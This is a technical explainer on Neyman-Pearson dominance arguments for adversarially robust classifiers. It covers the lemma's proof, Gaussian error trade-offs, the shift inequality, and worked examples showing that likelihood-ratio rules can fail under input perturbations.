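# Neyman-Pearson dominance arguments in adversarially robust classification

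## What is compared when a robust classifier is set against a likelihood-ratio test?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as an image or a list of measurements, to one of a fixed number of classes. A robust classifier still gives the right answer when someone alters the input slightly to fool it. Neyman-Pearson dominance arguments are proofs about how good such a classifier can be. They are named after the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The lemma shows that the best way to choose between two fully specified hypotheses is to calculate how probable the observation is under each, take the ratio, and compare it with a threshold. This procedure is called a likelihood-ratio test. The dominance arguments show that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier, even a deep neural network, can be matched or beaten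 by a likelihood-ratio test. This remains true when an adversary tampers with the inputs.

### Adversarial perturbations

NIST, the US standards agency, classifies this kind of tampering as an evasion attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The attacker modifies the input without changing the trained model. The modified input, called an adversarial example, is close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction. When the input is an image, people often cannot see the change.

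Even classifiers trained to resist such changes lose a good deal of accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four of them. The best, a network called Swin-L, correctly labelled 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 photographs, but only 62.3% when an automated attack could move each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives accuracy with and without an attack for 186 models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the most robust model scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, with perturbations of up to 8 steps. The figures under attack may be too high, because an attack program that fails to fool a classifier may have missed a perturbation that would have worked.

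Bunzel also found that the robust models do worse than ordinary ones on clean images, trailing the best ordinary model by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of perturbation. A better network might do well on both clean and perturbed images, or the data might make that impossible. Testing more networks cannot settle the question, because the next one might succeed, but a proof that covers every classifier can, at least for data simple enough to describe mathematically.

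### A classifier is a test

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. Inputs of class +1 follow a probability distribution P₊, and inputs of class −1 follow P₋. A classifier splits the input space into two decision regions: S₊, where it answers +1, and S₋, where it answers −1. Only these regions matter for counting the classifier's errors. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, illustrate this with the functions x and x³, which have the same sign everywhere and therefore define the same classifier. Similarly, a network's size and training affect its errors only through the two regions.

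In statistical terms, the null hypothesis is that the observation came from P₊, and the alternative is that it came from P₋. A test is a rule for when to reject the null hypothesis, and its rejection region is the set of observations that lead to rejection. If rejecting means answering −1, the rejection region is S₋. Reid and Williamson (2009) write in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* that a statistical test is any function that assigns each observation to one of the two distributions, and that people in machine learning usually call such a function a classifier.

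| Classification | Hypothesis testing | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Class +1 | Null hypothesis | P₊ |
| Class −1 | Alternative hypothesis | P₋ |
| Decision region for the answer −1 | Rejection region | S₋ |
| Error on class +1 | Level, α | P₊(S₋) |
| Error on class −1 | One minus power, β | P₋(S₊) = 1 − P₋(S₋) |

Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, so a powerful test makes few errors on class −1. Reid and Williamson write β for the power, but here β is always the error. Machine-learning textbooks call α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. Those names would be confusing here because the "positive" finding would be the answer −1.

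A likelihood-ratio test outputs −1 when p₋(x)/p₊(x) exceeds a threshold t, where p₋ and p₊ are the densities of the two distributions. Each t defines one such test. Raising t shrinks S₋, which lowers α and raises β.

The correspondence between classification and hypothesis testing is imperfect in everyday practice. Li and Tong (2020), in *Statistical hypothesis testing versus machine-learning binary classification*, point out that a statistical test normally uses a whole sample of observations to reach one decision and has no labelled examples to learn from, whereas a classifier makes a separate decision about every input and is usually trained on labelled data. Neither difference matters for the arguments here, because they concern a decision about a single observation and take P₊ and P₋ as known, so there is nothing to learn. The limit they place on performance therefore holds however much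 training data is available. Which class is called the null hypothesis is also a matter of convention here, since neither class is treated as the default belief.

### Standard risk and robust risk

Write π for the proportion of inputs that belong to class +1. The standard risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on an unperturbed input:

R_std = π·P₊(S₋) + (1 − π)·P₋(S₊).

This is just the average of α and β, weighted by how common the classes are.

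For the robust risk, fix a radius ε and let an adversary add to the input any vector δ of length at most ε. The adversary knows the classifier, the input and its true class. The robust risk is the probability that at least one permitted δ leads to a wrong answer:

R_rob(ε) = P(for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the answer at x + δ differs from y).

Length here means ordinary Euclidean length unless the text says otherwise. (The image figures above come from attacks that bound the change in each colour value separately, which is a different norm.)

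The "for some δ" inside the probability is awkward to work with, but a change of viewpoint removes it. Take an input x of class +1. The adversary succeeds if x + δ lands on some point s of S₋. Then x = s − δ, and since −δ is no longer than δ, the input x lies within distance ε of S₋. Conversely, if x lies within ε of a point s in S₋, the adversary can choose δ = s − x and succeed. So the inputs of class +1 that the adversary can spoil are exactly those in the set

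S₋ + B_ε = {s + b : s in S₋, ‖b‖ ≤ ε},

where B_ε is the ball of radius ε around the origin. This set is the expansion of S₋, meaning the region itself plus a margin of width ε all the way round. The same reasoning applies to class −1 with S₊ in place of S₋, and weighting the two classes by their proportions gives

R_rob(ε) = π·P₊(S₋ + B_ε) + (1 − π)·P₋(S₊ + B_ε).

At ε = 0 there is no margin, and the formula reduces to the standard risk. For positive ε, the two expanded regions overlap in a strip along the decision boundary, and an input in that strip counts as an error whichever class it came from. The adversary no longer appears in the formula, which leaves the geometric question of how much probability a region gains when it grows by ε in every direction.

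*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives rigorous versions of several definitions in use. In the definition above, the true class stays fixed while the input moves, even if the input ends up somewhere the other class is more common. So even the classifier with the smallest possible standard risk can have a positive robust risk, and a robust risk of zero requires classes that lie at least 2ε apart. Another definition, prediction-change risk, counts every input whose answer the adversary can alter, whether or not the original answer was correct. Under that definition, a classifier that always answers +1 is perfectly robust, however often it is wrong.

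Pydi and Jog also prove that expanding a Lebesgue measurable region in Euclidean space never produces a set too irregular to have a well-defined probability. Every region anyone is likely to write down is Lebesgue measurable, so a theorem about "any classifier" can cover every classifier likely to be defined in that space.

### Two Gaussian classes

The model of the data that these arguments use most is

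x | y ~ N(yμ, I), where y = +1 with probability π and y = −1 with probability 1 − π.

Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points with spread 1 in every direction, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. This setup loses no generality, because shifting and rescaling the axes, and rescaling ε to match, brings any two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread into this form. Apart from π and ε, the difficulty of the problem depends only on the length of μ, which is half the distance between the centres.

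In this model the likelihood-ratio tests take a very simple shape. The ratio of the densities is

p₋(x)/p₊(x) = exp(−½‖x + μ‖² + ½‖x − μ‖²) = exp(−2 x·μ),

since the squared terms cancel. It exceeds the threshold t exactly when x·μ < c, with c = −½ ln t. So every likelihood-ratio test answers −1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to μ and +1 on the other. Each of its decision regions is a half-space, or a half-line if x is a single number. To set an arbitrary classifier against a likelihood-ratio test is, for these data, to set regions of any shape against two half-spaces.

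### Dominance

One classifier dominates another when its error is no larger on either class. For robust errors at radius ε, a classifier with regions S′₊ and S′₋ dominates one with regions S₊ and S₋ if

P₊(S′₋ + B_ε) ≤ P₊(S₋ + B_ε) and P₋(S′₊ + B_ε) ≤ P₋(S₊ + B_ε).

Dominance is a stronger claim than a lower average risk, because an average depends on π. Multiplying the first inequality by π and the second by 1 − π and adding the results shows that the dominating classifier has no larger risk at any π. Conversely, a classifier with no larger risk at every π satisfies both inequalities, which are the cases π = 1 and π = 0. A dominating classifier can therefore be used without knowing how common each class will be. The costs of errors need not be equal either. Hardt and Recht show that a classifier's expected cost is, up to a constant, a weighted combination of its error rates, so the dominating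 classifier does no worse as long as the weights are not negative.

A small example shows how the two notions differ. Let x be a single number, with μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and consider a classifier that outputs −1 only when x lies between −2 and 0. It outputs +1 when x is below −2, even though class −1 is much more likely there. The table compares this classifier with two threshold rules.

| Answers −1 when | Error on +1 | Error on −1 | Robust error on +1 | Robust error on −1 |
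|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 15.73% | 31.73% | 30.83% | 61.71% |
| x ≤ 0 | 15.87% | 15.87% | 30.85% | 30.85% |
| x ≤ −0.01 | 15.62% | 16.11% | 30.50% | 31.21% |

The threshold at 0 halves the interval rule's error on class −1, and its standard risk is lower unless class +1 makes up more than about 99.2% of all inputs. It does not dominate the interval rule, however, because it does very slightly worse on class +1. The threshold at −0.01, in the last row, beats the interval rule in every column. Neither threshold rule dominates the other, since each does better on a different class.

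The general argument in its present form comes from *Provable Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Classification*, by Dobriban, Hassani, Hong and Robey, which appeared online in 2020 and in an IEEE journal in 2023. Earlier researchers had used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to show that linear classifiers minimise the robust risk for two equally common Gaussian classes. The 2020 paper allows any class proportions and instead combines the Neyman-Pearson lemma with a geometric fact about Gaussian distributions.

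Their conclusion applies to the two-class Gaussian model with a Euclidean adversary whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ. For any classifier, there is a threshold c such that the rule that answers +1 when x·μ > c, and −1 otherwise, has standard and robust risks no larger than the classifier's. The same c works for both risks, and the proof treats each class separately, so it establishes dominance rather than just a better average. The threshold depends on the classifier it has to match, as the move from 0 to −0.01 illustrates, and no single threshold dominates every classifier. But that classifier can be anything, including a deep network trained by any method on any amount of data.

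## Why can no test beat the likelihood-ratio test at its own level?

A classifier can lower one of its error rates by raising the other. For example, a rule that always answers +1 makes no errors on class +1 and errs on every input of class −1. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) remarked that statisticians had often chosen their tests by "a happy intuition". To compare tests fairly, Neyman and Pearson fixed the level α first and then looked for the rejection region with the greatest power, which they called the best critical region.

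Fixing a level also has practical uses. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) wanted to find posts about real strikes on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site where censors delete many such posts. The deletions make strike posts rarer, so a classifier that minimises its average error gives them less weight. If the deletions are random within a class, they change the class proportion π but not P₊ or P₋, so the α and β of any given rule stay the same. Five standard methods wrongly discarded between 66.7% and 100% of the strike posts. With that error capped at 20%, versions of the same methods discarded 15.3% to 19.6%.

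Capping α limits how small β can be, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the smallest possible β. In what follows, α and β are error rates on unperturbed inputs.

### The statement

The lemma covers tests that sometimes answer at random. A randomised test is a function φ, where φ(x) is the probability of answering −1 at the input x. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which φ(x) is 1 on S₋ and 0 on S₊. The errors of a test are

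α(φ) = ∫ φ(x) p₊(x) dx and β(φ) = 1 − ∫ φ(x) p₋(x) dx,

with sums in place of integrals if the inputs are discrete. A likelihood-ratio test with threshold t has the form

φ*(x) = 1 where p₋(x) > t·p₊(x), φ*(x) = 0 where p₋(x) < t·p₊(x), and φ*(x) = η where the two sides are equal.

This is the same as comparing p₋/p₊ with t, but it avoids dividing by p₊ where p₊ is zero. The number η, between 0 and 1, is the probability of answering −1 at a tie.

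**Neyman-Pearson lemma.** For every α strictly between 0 and 1, some threshold t ≥ 0 and tie probability η give φ* a level of exactly α. No test of level α or less has greater power than this φ*.

To find t, take the smallest threshold at which P₊(p₋ > t·p₊) is no more than α. If this probability falls short of α, the tied inputs have enough probability under P₊ to make up the difference, and η is the fraction of them that the test has to reject:

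η = [α − P₊(p₋ > t·p₊)] / P₊(p₋ = t·p₊).

If the ties have probability zero, the level is already exact and η can be anything.

Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, gives an example with three possible inputs where the ties do matter.

| Input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P₊ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability under P₋ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

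Suppose the level is 0.35. Rejecting only at c uses 0.2 of it, and rejecting at b as well would use 0.5, which is too much. The threshold is therefore t = 1, and the test tosses a fair coin to decide whether to reject at b. Its level is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 and its power is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Without the coin toss, the best test within this level would reject only at c, with a power of 0.5.

### The proof

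Let φ be any test of level α or less. The whole proof comes from one product,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (p₋(x) − t·p₊(x)),

which is never negative, whatever φ is. There are three cases to check.

- Where p₋(x) > t·p₊(x), the second factor is positive. Here φ*(x) = 1, and φ(x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the first factor is zero or positive.
- Where p₋(x) < t·p₊(x), the second factor is negative. Here φ*(x) = 0, and φ(x) cannot be less than 0, so the first factor is zero or negative, and the product is again zero or positive.
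- Where p₋(x) = t·p₊(x), the second factor is zero, and so is the product.

Since the product is never negative, neither is its integral. Multiplying out and integrating term by term gives

0 ≤ ∫ (φ* − φ)(p₋ − t·p₊) dx = [power of φ* − power of φ] − t·[α − α(φ)].

Moving the last term to the other side,

power of φ* − power of φ ≥ t·[α − α(φ)] ≥ 0,

because t is not negative and the level of φ is at most α. This proves the lemma.

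Rejecting an input x adds to a test's level in proportion to p₊(x) and to its power in proportion to p₋(x). The likelihood-ratio test rejects the inputs with the highest ratio p₋(x)/p₊(x) first and stops at the threshold t, where it reaches the permitted level. Neyman and Pearson's proof compares this test's rejection region with a rival region of the same level. Once the overlap is removed, what remains of each region has the same probability under P₊. The likelihood ratio is at least t throughout the remainder of the test's region and at most t throughout the remainder of the rival, so the rival can have no more probability under P₋.

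### Which other tests are as good?

The proof also accounts for every bit of power that φ loses. Tabri writes the loss as a sum of three amounts, none of them negative. In the notation used here they are

- t·[α − α(φ)], for level that φ leaves unused;
- the integral of (1 − φ)(p₋ − t·p₊) over the inputs where the ratio exceeds t, for rejections that φ misses;
- the integral of φ·(t·p₊ − p₋) over the inputs where the ratio is below t, for rejections that φ should not have made.

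If a test φ matches the power of φ*, all three amounts must be zero. The second is zero only if φ = 1 wherever the ratio exceeds t, and the third only if φ = 0 wherever the ratio is below t, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. This is the converse of the lemma, that a most powerful test is itself a likelihood-ratio test, except possibly where the ratio equals the threshold. If t is positive, the test's false-positive probability must also equal the level.

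A most powerful test can treat ties in different ways. If the tied probability in Tabri's example were spread over several inputs rather than all at b, a test could always reject at some of them and never at the others, and be just as powerful, as long as the total came to 0.15. With two Gaussian classes there is no such choice, because the ties lie on a flat boundary that has probability zero.

### The trade-off for two Gaussian classes

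For the two Gaussian classes, the likelihood ratio is exp(−2 x·μ). It depends on x only through x·μ, so every likelihood-ratio test rejects on a half-space of the form x·μ < c. By the lemma, this half-space is the best rejection region at its level. Any classifier whose level is no higher, and whose region S₋ differs from the half-space by more than a set of probability zero, has a strictly larger β by the converse.

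The half-space comes from the equal spread of the two classes, and other pairs of distributions give other shapes. Neyman and Pearson worked out examples of both. For n normal observations with known spread and two candidate means, the best regions have flat boundaries, and the resulting test compares the sample mean with a threshold, as statisticians were already doing. For a known mean and two candidate spreads, the best regions are the inside or the outside of a sphere centred on that mean. With five observations and a level of 1%, the best test fails to detect a doubled standard deviation 42% of the time. An intuitive alternative is a test based on the sample variance, which measures spread around the sample mean even though the true mean is known, and this test fails 49% of the time.

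To find the errors of a half-space, let s = c/‖μ‖, the position of the boundary along the direction of μ, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Measured along the same direction, inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean ‖μ‖ and spread 1, and inputs of class −1 follow one with mean −‖μ‖ and spread 1. The other coordinates have the same distribution in both classes and carry no information. Therefore

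α = Φ(s − ‖μ‖) and β = 1 − Φ(s + ‖μ‖) = Φ(−s − ‖μ‖).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both and adding makes s cancel:

Φ⁻¹(α) + Φ⁻¹(β) = −2‖μ‖.

Any other classifier with the same α has a β at least as large, and Φ⁻¹ is an increasing function. So every classifier satisfies

Φ⁻¹(α) + Φ⁻¹(β) ≥ −2‖μ‖,

with equality exactly for half-spaces perpendicular to μ that answer −1 on the side of −μ. The number of dimensions does not appear. A million measurements per input allow no better trade-off than a single one, if the centres of the two classes are equally far apart. A common covariance matrix Σ in place of I changes little: as Xia and colleagues show, the boundary between two such Gaussians is still flat. The gap 2‖μ‖ then becomes the distance between the centres after a linear change of coordinates that makes both clouds round.

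Solving for β gives the trade-off curve, the smallest β attainable at each α:

β = Φ(−2‖μ‖ − Φ⁻¹(α)).

If ‖μ‖ = 1 and α = 0.05, then Φ⁻¹(α) = −1.645, so Φ⁻¹(β) is at least −2 + 1.645 = −0.355, and β is at least 36.1%. When x is a single number and μ = 1, the likelihood-ratio test attains this bound by answering −1 when x < −0.645, where the density of class −1 is more than 3.63 times that of class +1. Another rule with the same level answers −1 whenever x is more than 1.96 from the centre of class +1, on either side, and its β is 48.4%. Half of that rule's level comes from values above 2.96, where class −1 almost never occurs.

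The interval rule from the earlier example, which answers −1 only between −2 and 0, has a level of 15.73% and a β of 31.73%. By the same formula, the smallest possible β at that level is 16.00%, which a threshold at about −0.006 attains.

| Level α | Smallest β, ‖μ‖ = 0.5 | Smallest β, ‖μ‖ = 1 | Smallest β, ‖μ‖ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 74.0% | 36.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 61.1% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
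| 20% | 43.7% | 12.3% | 0.1% |

The threshold t is also the steepness of the curve. At ‖μ‖ = 1 and α = 5%, lowering α by a tenth of a percentage point raises the smallest β by about 0.36 of a point. At α = 1%, the threshold is about 14, and the same reduction raises the smallest β by about 1.4 points or slightly more. Each further reduction of the same size therefore raises β by more than the last, so the curve is convex.

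Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that the trade-off curve of any two distributions is convex. If a coin toss decides which of two tests to use, the errors of the combined test lie on the straight line between theirs, so the best attainable curve cannot rise above that line. They measure privacy using the trade-off curve for two unit Gaussians. Their null hypothesis is that a published result came from one dataset, and the alternative is that it came from another that differs in one person's record. They consider the person reasonably well protected if telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart Gaussians whose centres are 0.5 apart. When the centres are 3 apart, an attacker can hold both errors to about 7%, which leaves hardly any privacy.

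### The Gaussian shift inequality

The trade-off curve has an equivalent form that does not mention tests. Let Q and Q′ be two Gaussian distributions with spread 1 in every direction and centres a distance d apart. For any region A,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q(A)) − d) ≤ Q′(A) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q(A)) + d).

The Gaussian shift inequality limits how much the probability of a fixed region can change when the distribution moves. A move of length d changes Φ⁻¹ of that probability by at most d.

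The upper bound is the trade-off inequality in another notation. Let Q = P₊, Q′ = P₋, A = S₋ and d = 2‖μ‖. Then Q(A) is α and Q′(A) is the power 1 − β. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − β) = −Φ⁻¹(β), the trade-off inequality becomes

Φ⁻¹(1 − β) ≤ Φ⁻¹(α) + 2‖μ‖,

and applying Φ to both sides gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows from applying the upper bound to the complement of A, because a region can lose only as much probability as its complement gains.

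For example, suppose that A has probability 50% and the distribution moves by 0.5. The probability of A then lies between 30.9% and 69.1%. On a line, with the distribution centred at 0, the half-line x > 0 reaches the lower limit if the centre moves left and the upper limit if it moves right. The interval from −0.674 to 0.674 also starts at 50%, but it ends at 44.9% in either case, because it loses more probability at one end than it gains at the other.

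Bobkov (1999), in *The Size of Singular Component and Shift Inequalities*, states the inequality in an equivalent form, where the region shifts and the distribution stays fixed, and notes that half-spaces perpendicular to the shift attain the bounds. Liehr (2026), in *Cheeger's Isoperimetric Problem for Gaussian Mixtures*, adds that only these half-spaces do, apart from differences of probability zero, which agrees with the converse of the lemma. Bobkov also derives the inequality by treating a large shift as a succession of very small ones. Among regions of equal probability, the probability of a half-space perpendicular to the shift changes fastest under a very small shift.

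The inequality is useful when an adversary is present because an adversary can shift inputs. If every input of class +1 moves by the same vector δ, the distribution of that class moves by δ, and the inequality limits the effect on any region. (Certificates of robustness for smoothed classifiers use it too, though for a different purpose.)

### What the lemma needs

The lemma assumes little about the distributions, which need not be Gaussian or even continuous. Its proof doesn't restrict the shape of the regions or how the classifier computes its answers. The lemma does require two conditions.

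The first is a pair of fully specified distributions, which Neyman and Pearson called simple hypotheses. Their own example with normal means shows what can go wrong otherwise. If the alternative may have any mean above that of the null hypothesis, one region is best against all of these alternatives at once. If the mean may lie on either side, the best region is the upper tail against some alternatives and the lower tail against others, and no single test is most powerful against all of them. (When each hypothesis covers a whole family of distributions, statisticians often look for a least favourable pair, the two members that are hardest to tell apart.)

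The second is that each error must be an integral of the decision rule. In the formula for α, the input x contributes φ(x)p₊(x), whatever the test does at other inputs, so the proof could check the sign of the product one input at a time. Robust errors do not have this form, because whether an input of class +1 counts as an error at radius ε depends on the classifier's answers at every point within ε of it. Adding a single point to S₋ can therefore turn all the class +1 inputs within ε of that point into errors.

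## Why does the lemma not settle the matter once inputs can be perturbed?

The proof of the Neyman-Pearson lemma compares two tests one input at a time. Repeating it with robust errors shows where it stops working.

### The step that fails

Take classifiers that do not randomise, so that φ(x) is 1 on S₋ and 0 on S₊. For each input x, let M(x) be the largest value of φ within distance ε of x, and let m(x) be the smallest. The adversary can spoil an input of class +1 if the classifier answers −1 anywhere within reach, which means M(x) = 1. An input of class −1 is safe only if the classifier answers −1 everywhere within reach, which means m(x) = 1. The robust versions of level and power are therefore

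robust level = ∫ M(x) p₊(x) dx and robust power = ∫ m(x) p₋(x) dx.

The original proof relies on the product (φ* − φ)·(p₋ − t·p₊), which is never negative. With robust errors, and with M* and m* for the likelihood-ratio test, the corresponding expression is

(m* − m)·p₋ − t·(M* − M)·p₊.

The two brackets are now different functions, so the expression has no common factor and can be negative. If the likelihood ratio exceeds t at x but falls below t at some point within ε of x, then φ*(x) = 1, but m*(x) = 0 and M*(x) = 1. A rival that answers −1 throughout the neighbourhood of x has m(x) = M(x) = 1, and the expression equals −p₋(x).

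The standard risk can be minimised by choosing the more probable class at each input, regardless of how the classifier labels other inputs. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) call this property pointwise optimality in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. It fails when inputs can be perturbed, because the best label for an input then depends on the labels the classifier gives nearby inputs.

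### Four points

A small example shows how harmful this can be. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 4, the two classes are equally common, and P₋ is the mirror image of P₊.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P₊ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Probability under P₋ | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.025 |

The adversary can move an input by at most 1, so it can leave the input alone or shift it to a neighbouring number.

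The likelihood-ratio rule with threshold t = 1 assigns −1 to {1, 3} and +1 to {2, 4}. Its error is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10 on class +1 and 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 on class −1, so its standard risk is 0.10. No other rule has a standard risk this low. But every number has a neighbour that the rule assigns to the opposite class, so the adversary can cause an error on every input. The regions {1, 3} and {2, 4} both expand to {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the robust risk is 1.

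Now consider a rule that assigns −1 to {1, 2} and +1 to {3, 4}. It chooses the less probable label at both 2 and 3, and its standard risk is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. Its −1 region expands only to {1, 2, 3}, which has probability 0.20 under P₊, so the robust error on class +1 is 0.20. By symmetry, the robust error on class −1 is also 0.20. The robust risk is therefore 0.20, the lowest that any rule attains here.

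These numbers show which step of the proof fails. With t = 1, the original product comparing the two rules is 0.02 at points 2 and 3 and zero at points 1 and 4, so the likelihood-ratio rule does better. The robust expression is zero at points 2 and 3 and −0.80 at points 1 and 4. The likelihood-ratio rule gives the right answer at points 1 and 4, where most of the probability lies, but perturbing either input by one step can make its answer wrong.

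Changing the threshold on the likelihood ratio does not help. The table lists every likelihood-ratio rule for these distributions, with the single-threshold rule in the last row.

| Answers −1 on | Standard risk | Robust error on +1 | Robust error on −1 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no input | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {1} | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.56 |
| {1, 3} | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.11 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
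| every input | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| {1, 2} | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The most powerful test at level 0.10 therefore has a robust risk of 1, the maximum possible, and does worse than a rule that ignores its input. The dominance claim is false for these distributions because every likelihood-ratio rule has a robust error of 1 on at least one class, so none dominates the single-threshold rule in robust error.

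This outcome can occur even when the gain in standard risk is arbitrarily small. If we replace the probabilities 0.10 and 0.08 with 0.09 + g and 0.09 − g, for a small positive g, the likelihood-ratio rule's standard risk is only 2g lower than the single threshold's. Its robust risk is still 1, compared with 0.20 for the single threshold.

### Why ranking the inputs no longer works

Rejecting the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio first is the best order only if each input adds a fixed amount to the level. With robust error, the amount an input adds depends on which other inputs the test rejects. In the four-point example, rejecting only point 1 produces a robust error of 0.12 on class +1, because the adversary can also move inputs from 2 to 1. If the test already rejects point 2, adding point 1 leaves the robust error unchanged, since {2} and {1, 2} both expand to {1, 2, 3}. Adding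 point 3 to {1} raises the robust error from 0.12 to 1, although point 3 has a probability of only 0.08.

Pydi and Jog prove a general inequality for these costs. If v(A) is the probability of the expanded region A + B_ε, then

v(A ∪ C) + v(A ∩ C) ≤ v(A) + v(C)

for any two regions A and C. Ordinary probabilities satisfy this with equality. Expanded regions can overlap even where the original regions do not, and v counts the overlap only once, which favours rejection regions whose parts lie close together.

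Splitting the robust risk into two parts, as Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) do in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, also shows the harm from scattered regions. The first part is the standard risk, which is the only part the lemma controls. The second is the probability that the classifier answers correctly but the adversary can change the answer. They interpret this second part as a kind of perimeter, because it measures the probability in a strip along the decision boundary. The robust risk is 0.10 + 0.90 for the likelihood-ratio rule on {1, 3} and 0.12 + 0.08 for the single threshold.

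### When the better answer alternates

Suppose that, on a line, S₊ contains an interval shorter than 2ε with S₋ on both sides. Every point of the interval is within ε of S₋, so all class +1 inputs there already count as robust errors. Switching the interval to −1 therefore adds no robust errors on either class and may remove some on class −1.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that if the two distributions on the line have densities, some classifier with the lowest possible robust risk has decision regions made up entirely of intervals longer than 2ε. Where such a classifier switches from −1 to +1 at a point a, and the densities are continuous at the relevant points, the boundary satisfies

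π·p₊(a + ε) = (1 − π)·p₋(a − ε).

The condition compares the two densities at points 2ε apart, whereas the ordinary Bayes classifier compares them at the same point. It also yields only candidate boundaries. To find the best classifier, Frank combines the candidates in every permissible way and compares the total risks, thus choosing between whole classifiers rather than between answers at a point.

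Intervals somewhat longer than 2ε may not be worth keeping either. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies continuous inputs whose more probable class can alternate between neighbouring strips. A classifier can keep both answers, which leaves inputs near the boundary between the strips open to attack and adds error proportional to ε. Or it can erase one of the answers and accept ordinary errors in that strip. If the strip has width h, and the probability of its more probable class exceeds one half by about h^β, where β describes how smoothly the class probabilities vary, erasing the answer adds error of about h^β × h = h^(β+1).

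Erasing a strip therefore adds less risk than keeping it when its width h is well below ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, that means strips narrower than about 0.1, up to a constant factor, which is several times the minimum length of 2ε. Similarly, at points 2 and 3 the single-threshold rule adds 0.02 to the standard risk but avoids nearly all of the damage from the adversary.

### A failure without alternation

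The likelihood-ratio rule can also fail when its boundary is flat. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case with two equally common classes and d + 1 features. The first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability p, say 95%. The other d features are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1. Each of these is a weak predictor on its own, but their average is very informative if d is large. With η = 3/√d, the sign of the average gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

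The adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, which is only 0.06 when d = 10,000 but is enough to shift a mean from η to −η. A perturbed input of class +1 whose first feature is +1 then has exactly the same distribution as an unperturbed input of class −1 whose first feature is misleadingly +1. A classifier that labels those unperturbed inputs correctly must therefore mislabel the perturbed ones.

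Tsipras and colleagues use this kind of conflict to prove that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p is 95%. The likelihood-ratio rule with t = 1 is at least as accurate as the sign of the average, so its robust accuracy here is at most about 2.6%. A rule that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary.

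This example is consistent with the dominance result for two Gaussian classes because it falls outside that theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than half the distance between the centres, but here the adversary can move the Gaussian features of one class exactly onto those of the other. The first feature is also not Gaussian. The example shows that a flat boundary is not enough to make a likelihood-ratio rule robust.

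### How common is the conflict?

Both examples use perturbations large compared with either the spacing between the points or the distance between the class means. The conflict is often mild for a fixed distribution and a small enough ε. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the best robust region with the region of the ordinary Bayes classifier. They assume that the difference between the class-weighted densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Under this assumption, the two regions differ within any bounded part of the input space by a distance of at most order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and order √ε if it has corners.

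The best robust classifier usually resembles the likelihood-ratio rule when perturbations are small, but the bounds contain constants that depend on the densities. The bounds do not show that any likelihood-ratio rule is optimal against the adversary, let alone that one dominates every other classifier at a given ε.

### Does every expanded region have a probability?

Pydi and Jog proved that expanded regions have well-defined probabilities in Euclidean space, but even there the result is not obvious. Probability theory normally starts from Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. An expanded region is a union of possibly uncountably many balls, one around each point of the original region. Pydi and Jog show that the expansion of a Borel set need not be Borel.

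Their counterexample begins with a Borel subset of a flat square whose projection onto one axis is not Borel. They bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius ε, so that every point of the subset lies exactly ε from the cylinder's axis. The expanded set then meets the axis in that non-Borel projection. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) credits them with showing that such sets exist in every dimension above one.

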